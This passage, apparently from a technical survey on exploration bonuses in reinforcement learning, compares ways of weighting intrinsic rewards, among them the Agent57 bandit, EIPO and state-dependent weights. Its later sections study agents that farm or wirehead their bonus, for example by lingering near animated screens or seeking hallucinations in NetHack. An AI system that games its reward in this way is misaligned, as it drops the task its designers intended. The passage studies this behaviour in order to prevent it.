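The intrinsic return is summed across episodes. After the right door, the agent receives 0.2 at every step forever, for a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. After the wrong door, it receives nothing for one step and then returns to the entrance, so its return is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8.

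| Return from the entrance | Right door | Wrong door | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic, with coefficient 2 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Intrinsic, continuing across episodes | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Sum in RND's design | 21.96 | 19.8 | 2.16 |

The intrinsic return is about ten times the extrinsic return, but the choice of door depends on the difference column, where the task reward contributes far more than the bonus. A large intrinsic return alone therefore does not show that the bonus controls the agent's behaviour.

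With a plain sum, a single discount factor of 0.99, and returns that stop at the end of the episode, the extrinsic return falls to 2 × 0.99^19 = 1.65. The bonuses from one pass through the corridor add up to 3.64, and the wrong door yields no return. The doors now differ in return by 5.29, and more than two thirds of that comes from the bonus. In a corridor of 200 rooms, the extrinsic return would be only 0.27 under this design, compared with 1.64 under RND's.

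Suppose the agent keeps training until the raw error falls to 0.0004. If the designer fixed the scale at 0.02, the scaled bonus is now 0.02, and the intrinsic difference between the doors in RND's design shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. If the scale instead follows the recent spread down to 0.002, the scaled bonus is still 0.2 and every number in the table stays the same.

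## Setting and changing the weight

Scaling puts different bonuses into comparable units, but the designer still has to choose β. The simplest choice is one fixed weight for every task, but this works poorly in comparisons across Atari games.

### Evidence against a single fixed weight

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared four bonuses on 60 Atari games. The bonuses were RND, prediction error in inverse-model features, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. Each was added to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and the rest of the agent was kept fixed. The main baseline was Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Each agent trained for 200 million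 frames.

Every bonus was tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. The best weight was 0.00005 for RND, 0.005 for the inverse-model features, 0.0005 for CTS and 0.1 for PixelCNN. The CTS and PixelCNN bonuses use the same formula, 1/√N, yet their best weights differ by a factor of 200.

With these weights, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, far above ε-greedy. The gains didn't carry over. In the six other games with sparse rewards and difficult exploration, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, which was clearly the best method in Gravitar. Over all 60 games, each bonus helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. Some scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, show how much the effect varied:

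| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 |

A weight tuned on Montezuma's Revenge might be too large for easier games. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned CTS and RND on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. The best weight for CTS fell to 0.0001, while the best for RND stayed the same. Scores rose in the games used for tuning, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside that set. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

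These results are weaker evidence about RND's full design. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, used only the RND bonus and left out the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical. Rainbow may also need a bonus less than older agents do, because it replays surprising experiences more often and can learn from a rare event without encountering it again.

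Chen, Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. They trained agents on 61 Atari games, mostly for 49 million frames, with at least five runs per game. A randomly chosen run with RND beat a randomly chosen run without a bonus 49% of the time (95% confidence interval: 46% to 52%). RND raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from almost 0 to 2,280 but cut the score in James Bond from 13,416 to 3,972. The researchers attribute such losses to agents that keep exploring when they could already be collecting plenty of task reward.

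### Sweeping over fixed weights

The least complicated remedy is to choose a separate fixed weight for each task by trial. A designer can do this in four steps:

1. Train without a bonus, in case the task doesn't need one.
2. Measure the typical size of both rewards and estimate the β at which they contribute equally to the return.
3. Train with several weights above and below that value, each a few times larger than the last, using several random seeds.
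4. Compare the agents on task reward alone, then repeat the best setting with new seeds.

The last step matters because the best of several noisy results is partly lucky.

A sweep requires no change to the learning algorithm, and its result is easy to check. The main drawback is the amount of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues tried eight weights for CTS and ran each one five times for 200 million frames, or 8 billion frames in total for one bonus in one game.

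A weight tuned for one task may also be useless for the next. Chen and colleagues tried five weights for RND in each of six games. The weight that made the bonus about equal to the task reward was 5 in Venture and 388 in Enduro. Making the bonus about equal to the task reward greatly improved RND in James Bond but made it worse in Yars' Revenge. They also could not have guessed the right weight from how hard a game is to explore. James Bond counts as easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the task reward worked better there than a very small one.

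A sweep over weights can't show which one is best if no agent ever finds the task reward, because every weight then scores zero. The designer can instead compare how much of the environment each agent reached, but the weight that gives the widest coverage may still be too large once the agent has found the reward.

### Reducing the weight on a schedule

A decay schedule starts with a heavy bonus and reduces it as training proceeds. The linear version is

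β(k) = β_max − (k/K) × (β_max − β_min)

for the first K updates, after which β stays at β_min. An exponential schedule instead multiplies β by a constant slightly below 1 at each update.

Chen and colleagues tested a linear schedule for the bonus weight. Their text describes a falling weight, but their printed formula gives a rising one, so the formula has to be reversed to match the text. With the task reward normalised, RND with a fixed weight beat PPO without a bonus in 54% of comparisons, and the schedule raised this to 57%. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent scored 2,217 with the schedule and 2,500 with the fixed weight.

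The schedule lowers β over time regardless of what the agent has found. If β reaches zero when an agent has explored only half of the 20-room corridor, the agent must find the other ten doors by luck, with a 1 in 1,024 chance per attempt. If β falls too slowly, the bonus distracts the agent for most of training. Some tasks need more exploration late in training. In the game Carnival, an agent with an automatically adjusted weight improved sharply near the end of training, as its bonus weight was rising.

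A designer can reduce the first risk by starting the decay only after the agent has earned task reward in, say, a hundred episodes. Continuing to train for some time at β_min also helps, because old bonuses remain in the value estimates after the weight has fallen.

### A family of policies and a bandit

An agent can also use several weights at once. *Never Give Up* trains 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight β and discount factor. One network represents all 32 and receives the policy's index as an extra input. Policies with a small β have a high discount factor, so they take into account task reward far in the future, while policies with a large β have a lower one. The system chooses one policy at random at the start of each episode.

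The policy with β = 0 tries only to earn task reward, but it can learn from what the exploring policies find. The designer chooses a range of weights instead of a single one. In the version with 16 policies in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, policy 0 has a weight of 0, policy 15 has the maximum, β_max, and the others follow an S-shaped curve:

β_i = β_max × σ(8(2i − 14)/14), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

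This gives policy 4 about 3% of the maximum, policy 7 half of it, and policy 10 about 97%. Eleven of the 16 policies therefore explore either very little or almost as much as possible.

Random choice uses useless weights as often as useful ones. *Agent57* replaces it with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each option, or arm, is one pair of weight and discount factor. The bandit's reward is the total task reward from the episode, without the bonus. After trying each arm once, the bandit picks an arm at random in half of the episodes. In the other half, it adds a count bonus to each arm's average task reward and picks the arm with the highest score, as in the earlier slot-machine example. Both the average and the count cover only the last 160 episodes, because a weight that was useful early in training may not stay useful. Each copy of the agent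 has its own bandit, since the copies act with different amounts of randomness. Another bandit, which picks randomly only 1% of the time, selects the policy for evaluation.

The best arm often changed during training. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, the evaluation bandit tended to select exploratory policies at first and later moved towards policies with smaller weights and higher discount factors. In Hero, it generally selected a large β throughout, so one fixed schedule could not have suited both patterns.

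Agent57 scored above the human benchmark in all 57 test games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up. Not all of this improvement came from changing the bonus weight. R2D2, which has no novelty bonus, rose from 52 games to 54 with a bandit that chose only among discount factors. On ten difficult games, the bandit raised R2D2's average score by nearly 20 percentage points, with each game's score capped at 100% of the human level. The bandit added less to a version of Never Give Up that had separate networks for the two rewards.

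The separate networks matter because very different weights can require opposite behaviour. Agent57 tested this in a 15 × 15 room where an agent has up to 200 steps to find a coin, and touching the coin ends the episode. The best policy for the task goes straight to the coin, while a policy with a heavy bonus avoids it and visits every other square. As the largest weight in the family increased, a single network had difficulty representing both policies, and even the policy with β = 0 had trouble reaching the coin. Separate networks made the agent much less sensitive to the size of the largest weight.

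A bandit can also undervalue exploration that benefits another policy. If an exploratory policy finds a new area but earns no task reward there, its average doesn't rise, even if the β = 0 policy later uses the discovery. The bandit's random choices partly compensate. Before any policy has earned task reward, all the averages are equal, and the bandit spreads its choices about evenly, as Never Give Up does. The method also needs many episodes. Agent57 took 5 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in its first 51 games and 78 billion to pass it in the last, Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that the bandit's settings did not seem very important.

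### Learning the weight from the task return

A system can adjust β by gradient ascent on the task return instead of choosing it from a list. A policy update depends on β, and the updated policy determines how much task reward the agent earns, so the system can calculate how a small change in β would have affected that reward.

Suppose the policy has parameters θ. Let g_E be the gradient of the task return, the direction in which changing θ raises it fastest, and let g_I be the same for the intrinsic return. With a step size a, one update on the summed reward gives

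θ′ = θ + a(g_E + βg_I)

Increasing β slightly moves θ′ in the direction a·g_I. By the chain rule, the effect on the task return is

dJ_E/dβ = a × g_E(θ′) · g_I(θ)

where J_E is the expected task return and the dot is the inner product of the two gradients. The system increases β if the change that collects more bonus also collects more task reward, and reduces β if the two directions conflict.

The same calculation can train a whole intrinsic reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses a neural network to generate the reward. The policy learns from the sum of this reward and the task reward, and the network's parameters then move in the direction that raises the updated policy's task return. The designer doesn't have to define novelty in advance, but the method doesn't ensure that the learned reward measures novelty or eventually shrinks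 to zero.

Setting an exploration bonus by gradient learning has two weaknesses. If the agent has never received task reward, its estimate of g_E is zero and β doesn't change. The formula also includes the effect of only one policy update, but visiting a new room may lead to task reward thousands of updates later. Including more updates takes more memory and computation, and makes the gradient noisier. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020) trains the intrinsic reward over many complete lifetimes of an agent, so the learned reward can encourage exploration with delayed benefits. This requires many related tasks to train on.

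### Constraining the task return

Chen and colleagues adjust the weight by treating good task performance as a constraint. Their method is Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO. Let J_E(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let J_S(π) be its expected return from the summed reward, with the bonus already multiplied by a fixed β. Ordinary training maximises J_S, and the resulting policy may earn less task reward than the agent could have earned. EIPO states the problem differently:

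maximise J_S(π) subject to J_E(π) = max J_E(π′)

The maximum is over all possible policies π′. The agent may pursue the bonus only in ways that do not reduce its task reward. If several policies are equally good at the task, it chooses the one that collects the most bonus.

A standard method for such problems introduces a Lagrange multiplier, α, which acts as a price for breaking the constraint:

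min over α ≥ 0, max over π: J_S(π) + α[J_E(π) − max J_E(π′)]

The term in brackets is zero if π performs the task as well as possible and negative otherwise. When it is negative, the minimisation raises α, which increases the penalty for the shortfall.

The terms that depend on π combine into a single return, in which each step pays

(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Dividing the objective by 1 + α doesn't change which policy is best, so the effective bonus weight is β/(1 + α), which adjusts automatically as the multiplier α changes. With β = 1, the method's starting value of α = 0.5 gives an effective weight of 0.67, and α = 9 would give 0.1.

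The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy to estimate it. The mixed policy, π_M, pursues both rewards, and the task policy, π_T, pursues only the task reward. The system adjusts α by comparing them:

α ← α − h × [J_E(π_M) − J_E(π_T)]

where h is a small step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, α falls. At the start of a task with sparse rewards, both policies usually earn nothing, so α stays the same and the mixed policy can explore.

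Estimating both returns directly would require fresh experience from both policies at every update. EIPO avoids this by training each policy on experience from the other. For the mixed policy, the quantity to maximise is its return at the current α, minus αJ_E(π_T). Let V_T(s) be the task return that π_T expects from state s, so that J_E(π_T) is the average of V_T at the starting state s₀. The following identity spreads that starting value over the steps of an episode:

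−αV_T(s₀) = Σ γ^t [αγV_T(s_{t+1}) − αV_T(s_t)]

All the values on the right cancel except the first. Adding the rewards at each step gives the signal on which the mixed policy trains, where r_E is the task reward, r_I is the bonus multiplied by β, and s′ is the next state:

r_E + r_I + α[r_E + γV_T(s′) − V_T(s)]

The part in brackets is the task policy's advantage. The mixed policy thus receives both rewards, plus α times that advantage.

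The same argument gives the task policy the signal αr_E + γV_M(s′) − V_M(s), where V_M predicts the mixed policy's summed return. In an exact calculation, the two value terms add up to a constant, so the task policy maximises task reward alone. In practice, Chen and colleagues left α out of V_M because the network had trouble learning a target that changed whenever α did.

Training on another policy's experience requires a correction. If the mixed policy would take an action more often than the task policy that generated the data, the action should count for more. EIPO weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action and, like PPO, clips the ratio to a narrow range, here 0.9 to 1.1. The correction works only while the policies are similar.

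The algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task policy learns from the experience.
2. When this stage stops making progress, the roles switch. The task policy acts, and the mixed policy learns.
3. When the second stage stops making progress, the system updates α and returns to the first.

Switching after every update hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn. In both stages, the acting policy also keeps training on its own reward. The two policies share most of their network, and without this extra training, an update to one could damage the other.

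### What EIPO achieved

Chen and colleagues first compared the agents on a small map with a goal at the top and coloured dots in a corridor at the bottom. The dots moved at the start of every episode, so the agent kept getting an RND bonus for seeing them. They distracted the plain RND agent, which did worse than PPO without a bonus, while EIPO did better than both. EIPO's multiplier fell until the agent began to find the goal, then levelled off and rose, and this rise reduced the weight of the bonus.

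On the 61 Atari games, they calculated how often each method beat PPO without a bonus:

| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| RND, fixed weight | 49% |
| RND, fixed weight, normalised task reward | 54% |
| The same with a falling weight | 57% |
| The same with a separate task policy, kept close to the exploring one | 51% |
| EIPO | 65% |

EIPO scored 2,485 in Montezuma's Revenge and 15,352 in James Bond, slightly above the better of RND and plain PPO in each. It also beat RND in the six games used to try different weights for RND. But it didn't always keep the benefit of the bonus. In Gopher, RND scored 13,036 and plain PPO 5,544, while EIPO scored 4,929.

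The results are less clear for games in which RND had beaten plain PPO. On these games, EIPO's average score relative to PPO was higher than RND's, but the confidence intervals were very wide and EIPO's median was lower (1.13 compared with 1.22 for RND). Choosing games this way also favours RND somewhat.

Chen and colleagues credit much of the improvement to changing the weight during training. But α stayed roughly between 0.2 and 0.8 in the Atari games, so the effective weight varied only between about 0.83β and 0.56β. By comparison, the sweep covered weights thousands of times apart. Much of the gain may therefore come from training two policies on each other's experience, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of α.

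With EIPO, the designer still has to choose β, the starting value of α and its step size. The gains were less consistent when the bonus was prediction error in inverse-model features instead of RND, which may mean that the right values depend on the bonus. The constraint is also weak if the task policy is stuck at a poor solution, because the mixed policy satisfies it by matching that policy.

### A different weight in each state

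The methods described so far apply one weight to every state the agent visits in an episode. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight vary between states. If only one of a building's two wings leads to the goal, new rooms in both wings may receive the same novelty score, but only the rooms in that wing are useful for the task.

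Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to produce a weight β(s) between 0.1 and 2 for each state s. The total reward is

extrinsic reward + 0.001 × β(s) × intrinsic reward

The intrinsic reward is prediction error in inverse-model features, standardised within each batch, with negative values replaced by zero. The weight network learns to set the weight β(s) to maximise the correlation between the weighted bonus and the discounted task return that follows. If a surprising step near a key usually precedes success and an equally surprising step in a dead end doesn't, the network raises the weight near the key and lowers it in the dead end. A small penalty keeps β(s) close to 1 unless there is evidence for another value. Maximising this correlation takes much less computation than differentiating through policy updates.

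Nguyen and Nguyen combined ACWI with PPO and tested it on five small grid tasks from MiniGrid, with five random seeds each. They compared it with five fixed weights from 0.1 to 2. In four tasks involving finding keys or opening doors, ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between seeds. It mainly improved speed and stability rather than the final score. In two of these tasks, they tracked the learned weights, which spread out during training and then mostly fell towards the minimum of 0.1.

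In the fifth task, a large empty room with one goal, ACWI had no clear advantage. Almost every episode returned zero, so the task return varied too little for the bonus to correlate with it. The weights stayed near 1, and the method acted like a fixed weight. ACWI therefore does not help choose a weight before the agent first finds the task reward, when exploration may matter most.

The weight network can also learn from a misleading correlation. Discounting makes the task return higher close to the goal, so states there may receive a large weight even if exploring them contributes nothing. The system standardises the bonus within each batch and keeps β(s) at or above 0.1, so some bonus remains however well the agent knows its environment.

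Nguyen and Nguyen don't make clear whether the factor of 0.001 also applied to the fixed weights in their comparison. If it didn't, even the smallest fixed weight was 50 times the largest that ACWI could use, and ACWI's improvement could come from a smaller bonus rather than from varying it by state. They also didn't test ACWI against EIPO or a bandit.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

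A designer can avoid adding the two rewards together by training one policy to explore and another to do the task. The exploration policy acts in the environment and learns from the bonus. The task policy learns from the same experience but uses only the task reward, so its objective stays the same however large the bonus is.

*An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration* (Şimşek and Barto, 2006) judges training only by the quality of the final task policy, so reward missed during training does not matter. The explorer is rewarded for improvements in the task policy's value estimates, which leads it to seek experience that is useful for the task. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney and colleagues, 2021) also uses separate policies for exploration and the task, in simulated robot control. It reports much faster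 learning when rewards are sparse and no loss when they are frequent. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer and colleagues) found that separate policies were less sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it decayed.

The difficulty is learning from another policy's experience, known as off-policy learning. Methods that adjust a policy directly must correct for the difference in behaviour. Suppose the explorer chooses each door in the 20-room corridor with probability 0.5, while the task policy chooses the right one with probability 0.95. Each correct choice then has a probability ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the explorer chooses correctly at all 20 doors, the ratios multiply to give that episode a weight of about 376,000, which could outweigh all the others in a batch. Clipping the ratios prevents this but introduces a bias, and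 works well only if the two policies behave similarly.

Q-learning doesn't need these ratios, because its target uses the best estimated action in the next state, whichever action the explorer takes. With a neural network, however, training on data from one place can distort the estimates for another. If the explorer uses up the bonus in the corridor and then spends all its time in a side wing, the estimates for the corridor may become wrong. No bonus remains to bring the explorer back, and the task policy never acts on the errors, so no new data corrects them.

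One remedy is to let the task policy act in some of the episodes. This brings back part of the original trade-off, since the designer must choose the share of episodes instead of β. Another remedy is to penalise the two policies for behaving differently, as Schäfer and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues tested an adaptation of this idea with PPO and RND, which is the method that won 51% of comparisons with plain PPO. It scored 42,300 in Star Gunner, twice plain PPO's score, but 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. A likely reason for the zero is that the penalty kept the explorer from going far, by holding it close to a task policy that had found no reward.

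### Choosing a method

A designer should first train without a bonus, because many tasks don't need one. If the agent rarely or never finds the task reward, how to use a bonus depends on how much training is feasible and how well the learning algorithm can use data from another policy.

| Situation | Method to try first | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and short training runs | Sweep over β | One set of runs for each weight | The weight doesn't suit the next task, or every weight scores zero |
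| The designer knows roughly when exploration should end | Decay schedule | A start time, an end time and a final weight | The bonus fades before the agent finds the reward |
| Many different tasks and a very large training budget | Family of policies with a bandit | Many policies, preferably with separate networks for the two rewards | The bandit undervalues exploration that helps another policy |
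| Many related tasks in which agents do find the reward | Intrinsic reward learned by gradient | Differentiation through policy updates | The gradient misses delayed benefits, and the reward may not run out |
| PPO, with no way of knowing whether a task needs exploration | EIPO | A second policy and a multiplier | The task policy gets stuck, or the settings don't suit the bonus |
| Agents sometimes find the reward, and only some areas are worth exploring | State-dependent weight | A small network | The weights don't adapt before the first reward |
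| Only the final policy matters, and the algorithm learns well off-policy | Separate explorer and task policy | A second policy and a rule for which one acts | The explorer's data doesn't cover what the task policy needs |

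## Recognising an agent that farms its bonus

Farming means collecting the bonus repeatedly without making progress on the task. It can give an agent a higher return than doing the task, depending on the size of the bonus, the distance to the task reward and the discount factor.

### When farming is worth more than the task

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect a weighted bonus of 0.01 at every step, or walk to a task reward of 1 that is 100 steps away and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus that stays constant is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0. The task reward is worth 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so an agent that maximises the discounted sum of bonus and task reward stays where it is.

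The break-even point follows from the cost of waiting. Each step of delay takes 1% off the discounted task reward of 0.37, or about 0.0037. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the next bonus is larger than that. For a task reward R at a distance of d steps, the agent gains by farming for another step if

weighted bonus > (1 − γ) × γ^d × R

A count bonus of 0.01/√n falls from 0.0038 on the seventh visit to a state to 0.0035 on the eighth. The best plan is therefore to collect seven bonuses and leave, which hardly delays the task. If the bonus never decays, as with a noisy television, the best plan is to stay forever.

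Farming lasts longer if the agent can visit many states. A side wing of 1,000 rooms, each worth seven visits, can occupy it for about 7,000 steps. The distance to the task reward matters even more. If the reward is 500 steps away, its discounted value is only 0.0066, and the count bonus in a single state stays above the break-even point for about 23,000 visits. Raising the discount factor for both rewards to 0.999 cuts this to about 270 visits. But for the reward 100 steps away, the same change delays the break-even point from the eighth visit to the 123rd.

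An agent that has never found the task reward estimates the value of pursuing it as zero, so any positive bonus outweighs it. When this agent farms the bonus, it isn't passing up a task reward it has already found.

### Forms of farming

The most obvious form of farming is repeating an event that earns a bonus. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave PPO agents a fixed bonus each time they picked up an object or changed the state of a door, with no limit on repeats. The task was DoorKey, a small gridworld where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All 20 agents farmed the bonus. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned an intrinsic return of 77, whereas solving the task could earn at most 1.

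An agent can sometimes farm its bonus by standing still. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a developer, Whidden, trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. His program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match. The agent soon learned to leave the first room, but then stayed in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. A higher threshold also makes the program ignore small changes that matter, so how well this fix works depends on the game.

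An agent can also prolong the episode to collect more bonuses. In MiniGrid tasks such as DoorKey, success at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the time limit. With T = 640, each step of delay lowers this reward by about 0.0014. If the return is undiscounted, a bonus larger than that at every step gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. Long episodes alone don't prove that this is happening, since an agent that can't solve the task also runs out of time.

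An agent may also farm its bonus by seeking danger, because danger stays novel. Burda and colleagues saw RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge jump over a skull, move in between laser gates, and step on and off disappearing bridges. By then, the agents' expected remaining task reward was small, so the break-even bonus was close to zero and even a small bonus could determine their behaviour.

Finally, an agent can interfere with the signal itself, which researchers call wireheading. It might erase its record of the places it has visited. It can also alter what it observes, as *Motif* (2023), a study led by Martin Klissarov and Pierluca D'Oro, describes in the dungeon game NetHack. The intrinsic reward came from a language model's assessment of the game's text messages, so it was not a novelty bonus. The agent learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then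 looked for another monster and avoided attacking it, while the hallucination kept changing how the monster looked. Dharna and colleagues include seeking hallucinations to feign success among their examples.

D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* reports that this behaviour appeared only when the agent trained on two rewards together, and only with some wordings of the language model's prompt. Each reward alone produced the behaviour the researchers wanted, so testing the bonus and the task reward separately would have missed the problem.

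### How bonuses changed behaviour in MiniGrid

Most studies of exploration bonuses report only how much reward the agents earned. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, also measured where the agents spent their time. They trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid tasks for about 2 million steps, with ten runs for each combination of task and bonus. They included tasks that PPO could learn without a bonus so that they had normal behaviour for comparison.

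The experiments tested three bonuses: the usual count bonus, a curiosity bonus based on inverse-model features, and an entropy bonus that rewarded the agent for having a more random policy. The weight of each bonus was tuned separately for every task.

To compare two trained agents, they ran each one for 5,000 steps on the same map and recorded the share of time it spent on every square. They then added up the absolute differences between the shares. A result of 0 means that both agents spent the same share of time on every square, and 2 means that they had no squares in common. Half the result is the share of time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. These are the average differences from the agent without a bonus on four of the tasks:

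| Task | Count | Entropy | Curiosity | Task reward compared with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | All three reached the maximum earlier |
| Empty room, 16 × 16 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 | Count and entropy learned slightly earlier |
| Four rooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 | All three earned less on average |
| Red and blue doors, 8 × 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 | Count and curiosity earned more, while entropy led to a poor policy |

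The four-room task gives the clearest sign of distraction. Agents with the entropy or curiosity bonus spent much of their time in the starting room and its neighbours, and found the goal less often than agents without a bonus. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. But the agents with bonuses did not cover more of the map, so slower learning could also explain the result.

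A large difference in behaviour isn't necessarily bad. In the empty room, the entropy agents behaved very differently from the agents without a bonus, but took a more efficient route to the goal. The agents without a bonus were also an imperfect standard, since two of their ten runs failed to learn a good policy in DoorKey and in the task with red and blue doors. The comparison doesn't include how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other, so part of each number in the table may be ordinary variation between runs.

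The fifth task was a 16 × 16 version of DoorKey. Agents without a bonus never learned it, while agents with the count bonus learned it in four of ten runs. Removing the bonus would therefore prevent farming, but agents would fail this task. The researchers also tried reward matching, a correction meant to leave the best policy unchanged, which reduced the distraction in some tasks but not others.

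### A capped reward that agents still exploited

One might expect a bonus with a fixed maximum to be safe, because an agent can gain only so much from it. Metoyer tested this with a reward based on needs, similar to hunger. The agent had a need to see new views, a need to pick things up and a need to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount at every step. The matching event reduced it. The total drive, D, was the sum of the squared needs:

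D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At every step, the agent received an intrinsic reward equal to the fall in D. D started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key at the start reduced one need to zero and earned a reward of 0.25. When the needs grew, D rose and the reward was negative.

Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T

Since D can't be negative, the total is at most 0.75 for any sequence of actions, with or without discounting.

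Metoyer then gave the agent an easy way to satisfy its needs. He changed MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks, to reset all three needs to zero, so taking it on the first step earned the full 0.75 at once.

The agent can earn more by solving the task than by abandoning it to press the button. An episode without success can return at most 0.75, and Metoyer found that solving the task could earn more than this in all 200 layouts he checked of each task. With the reset action available, the best routes he found involved pressing the button once or twice before reaching the goal, for a discounted return of at least 1.46.

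PPO did not find these routes. The next table shows how many of 20 runs solved each task. A run counts as solving a task if its success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. In some settings, the program normalised PPO's advantages within each small training batch.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalised | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
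|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 | 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to use a key to reach a ball, PPO with the task reward alone also solved the task in all 20 runs.

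Adding the reset action made the needs-based reward harmful. In DoorKey with normalised advantages, PPO solved the task in 11 of 20 runs on the task reward alone. It solved all 20 when the needs-based reward with slow growth was added, but only 1 when the reset action was added as well.

At the slower growth rate, the failing agents pressed the button on only 6% to 10% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions (14%). At the faster rate, they pressed it on 19% to 27%. Their policies stayed almost as random as possible. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their discounted intrinsic return was 93% to 96% of the maximum.

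He suggests an explanation that he did not test. A random policy presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so it probably collects most of the possible intrinsic reward without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then outweigh the rare task reward in PPO's updates. The training logs fit this explanation. The agents typically reached the goal by chance within about the first 27,000 steps, but very few of the agents that later failed had ever learned to reach it reliably.

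### The effect of a price

Metoyer also subtracted a cost from the reward for each press. He tested this in DoorKey with slow growth and normalised advantages, again with 20 runs for each cost:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical episode length | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 635 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 627 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 35 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 0.0% |

A rough calculation suggests why the change came between costs of 0.01 and 0.1. With no cost, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. In that time, each need grows from 0 to about 0.1, so D reaches about 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A press therefore earns about 0.03, which is more than a cost of 0.01 but less than 0.1.

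A penalty just large enough to deter farming may still slow learning. Averaged over training, the success rate was 60% with a penalty of 0.1 and 82% with a penalty of 1, compared with 90% when the button did nothing. In a real system, the designer also has to know about the exploit to penalise it.

### Farming at a loss

Some of Metoyer's agents farmed the needs-based reward even without the reset action, by picking up the key again and again. With normalised advantages, no agent did this in DoorKey when needs grew by 1/160 per step. At 1/60, 4 of 20 agents farmed, and the number rose to 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

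The farming agents lost reward by farming. At a growth rate of 1/20, they kept their need to pick things up low, but their other two needs rose almost to the maximum, and their intrinsic return was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. The break-even calculation would not have predicted this because it assumes that an agent chooses the best available return. A learning algorithm can settle on a repetitive habit even when it earns less than the alternatives.

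Two changes stopped the farming. When advantages were not normalised, no agent farmed the needs-based reward in DoorKey, although agents did farm the fixed bonus. Rewarding each event only once per episode also stopped it, and all 20 agents with that reward solved the task. In KeyCorridor, agents went through a phase of picking up the key many times per episode, but almost all stopped before training ended.

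### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer recorded his predictions before each main round of experiments. He groups them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 were not supported. The failures mostly concern when and why farming occurs:

- He expected a formula based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the bonus to predict how many agents would farm. Lowering γ to 0.95 should have left at most 2 farmers out of 10, but 7 farmed, as before.
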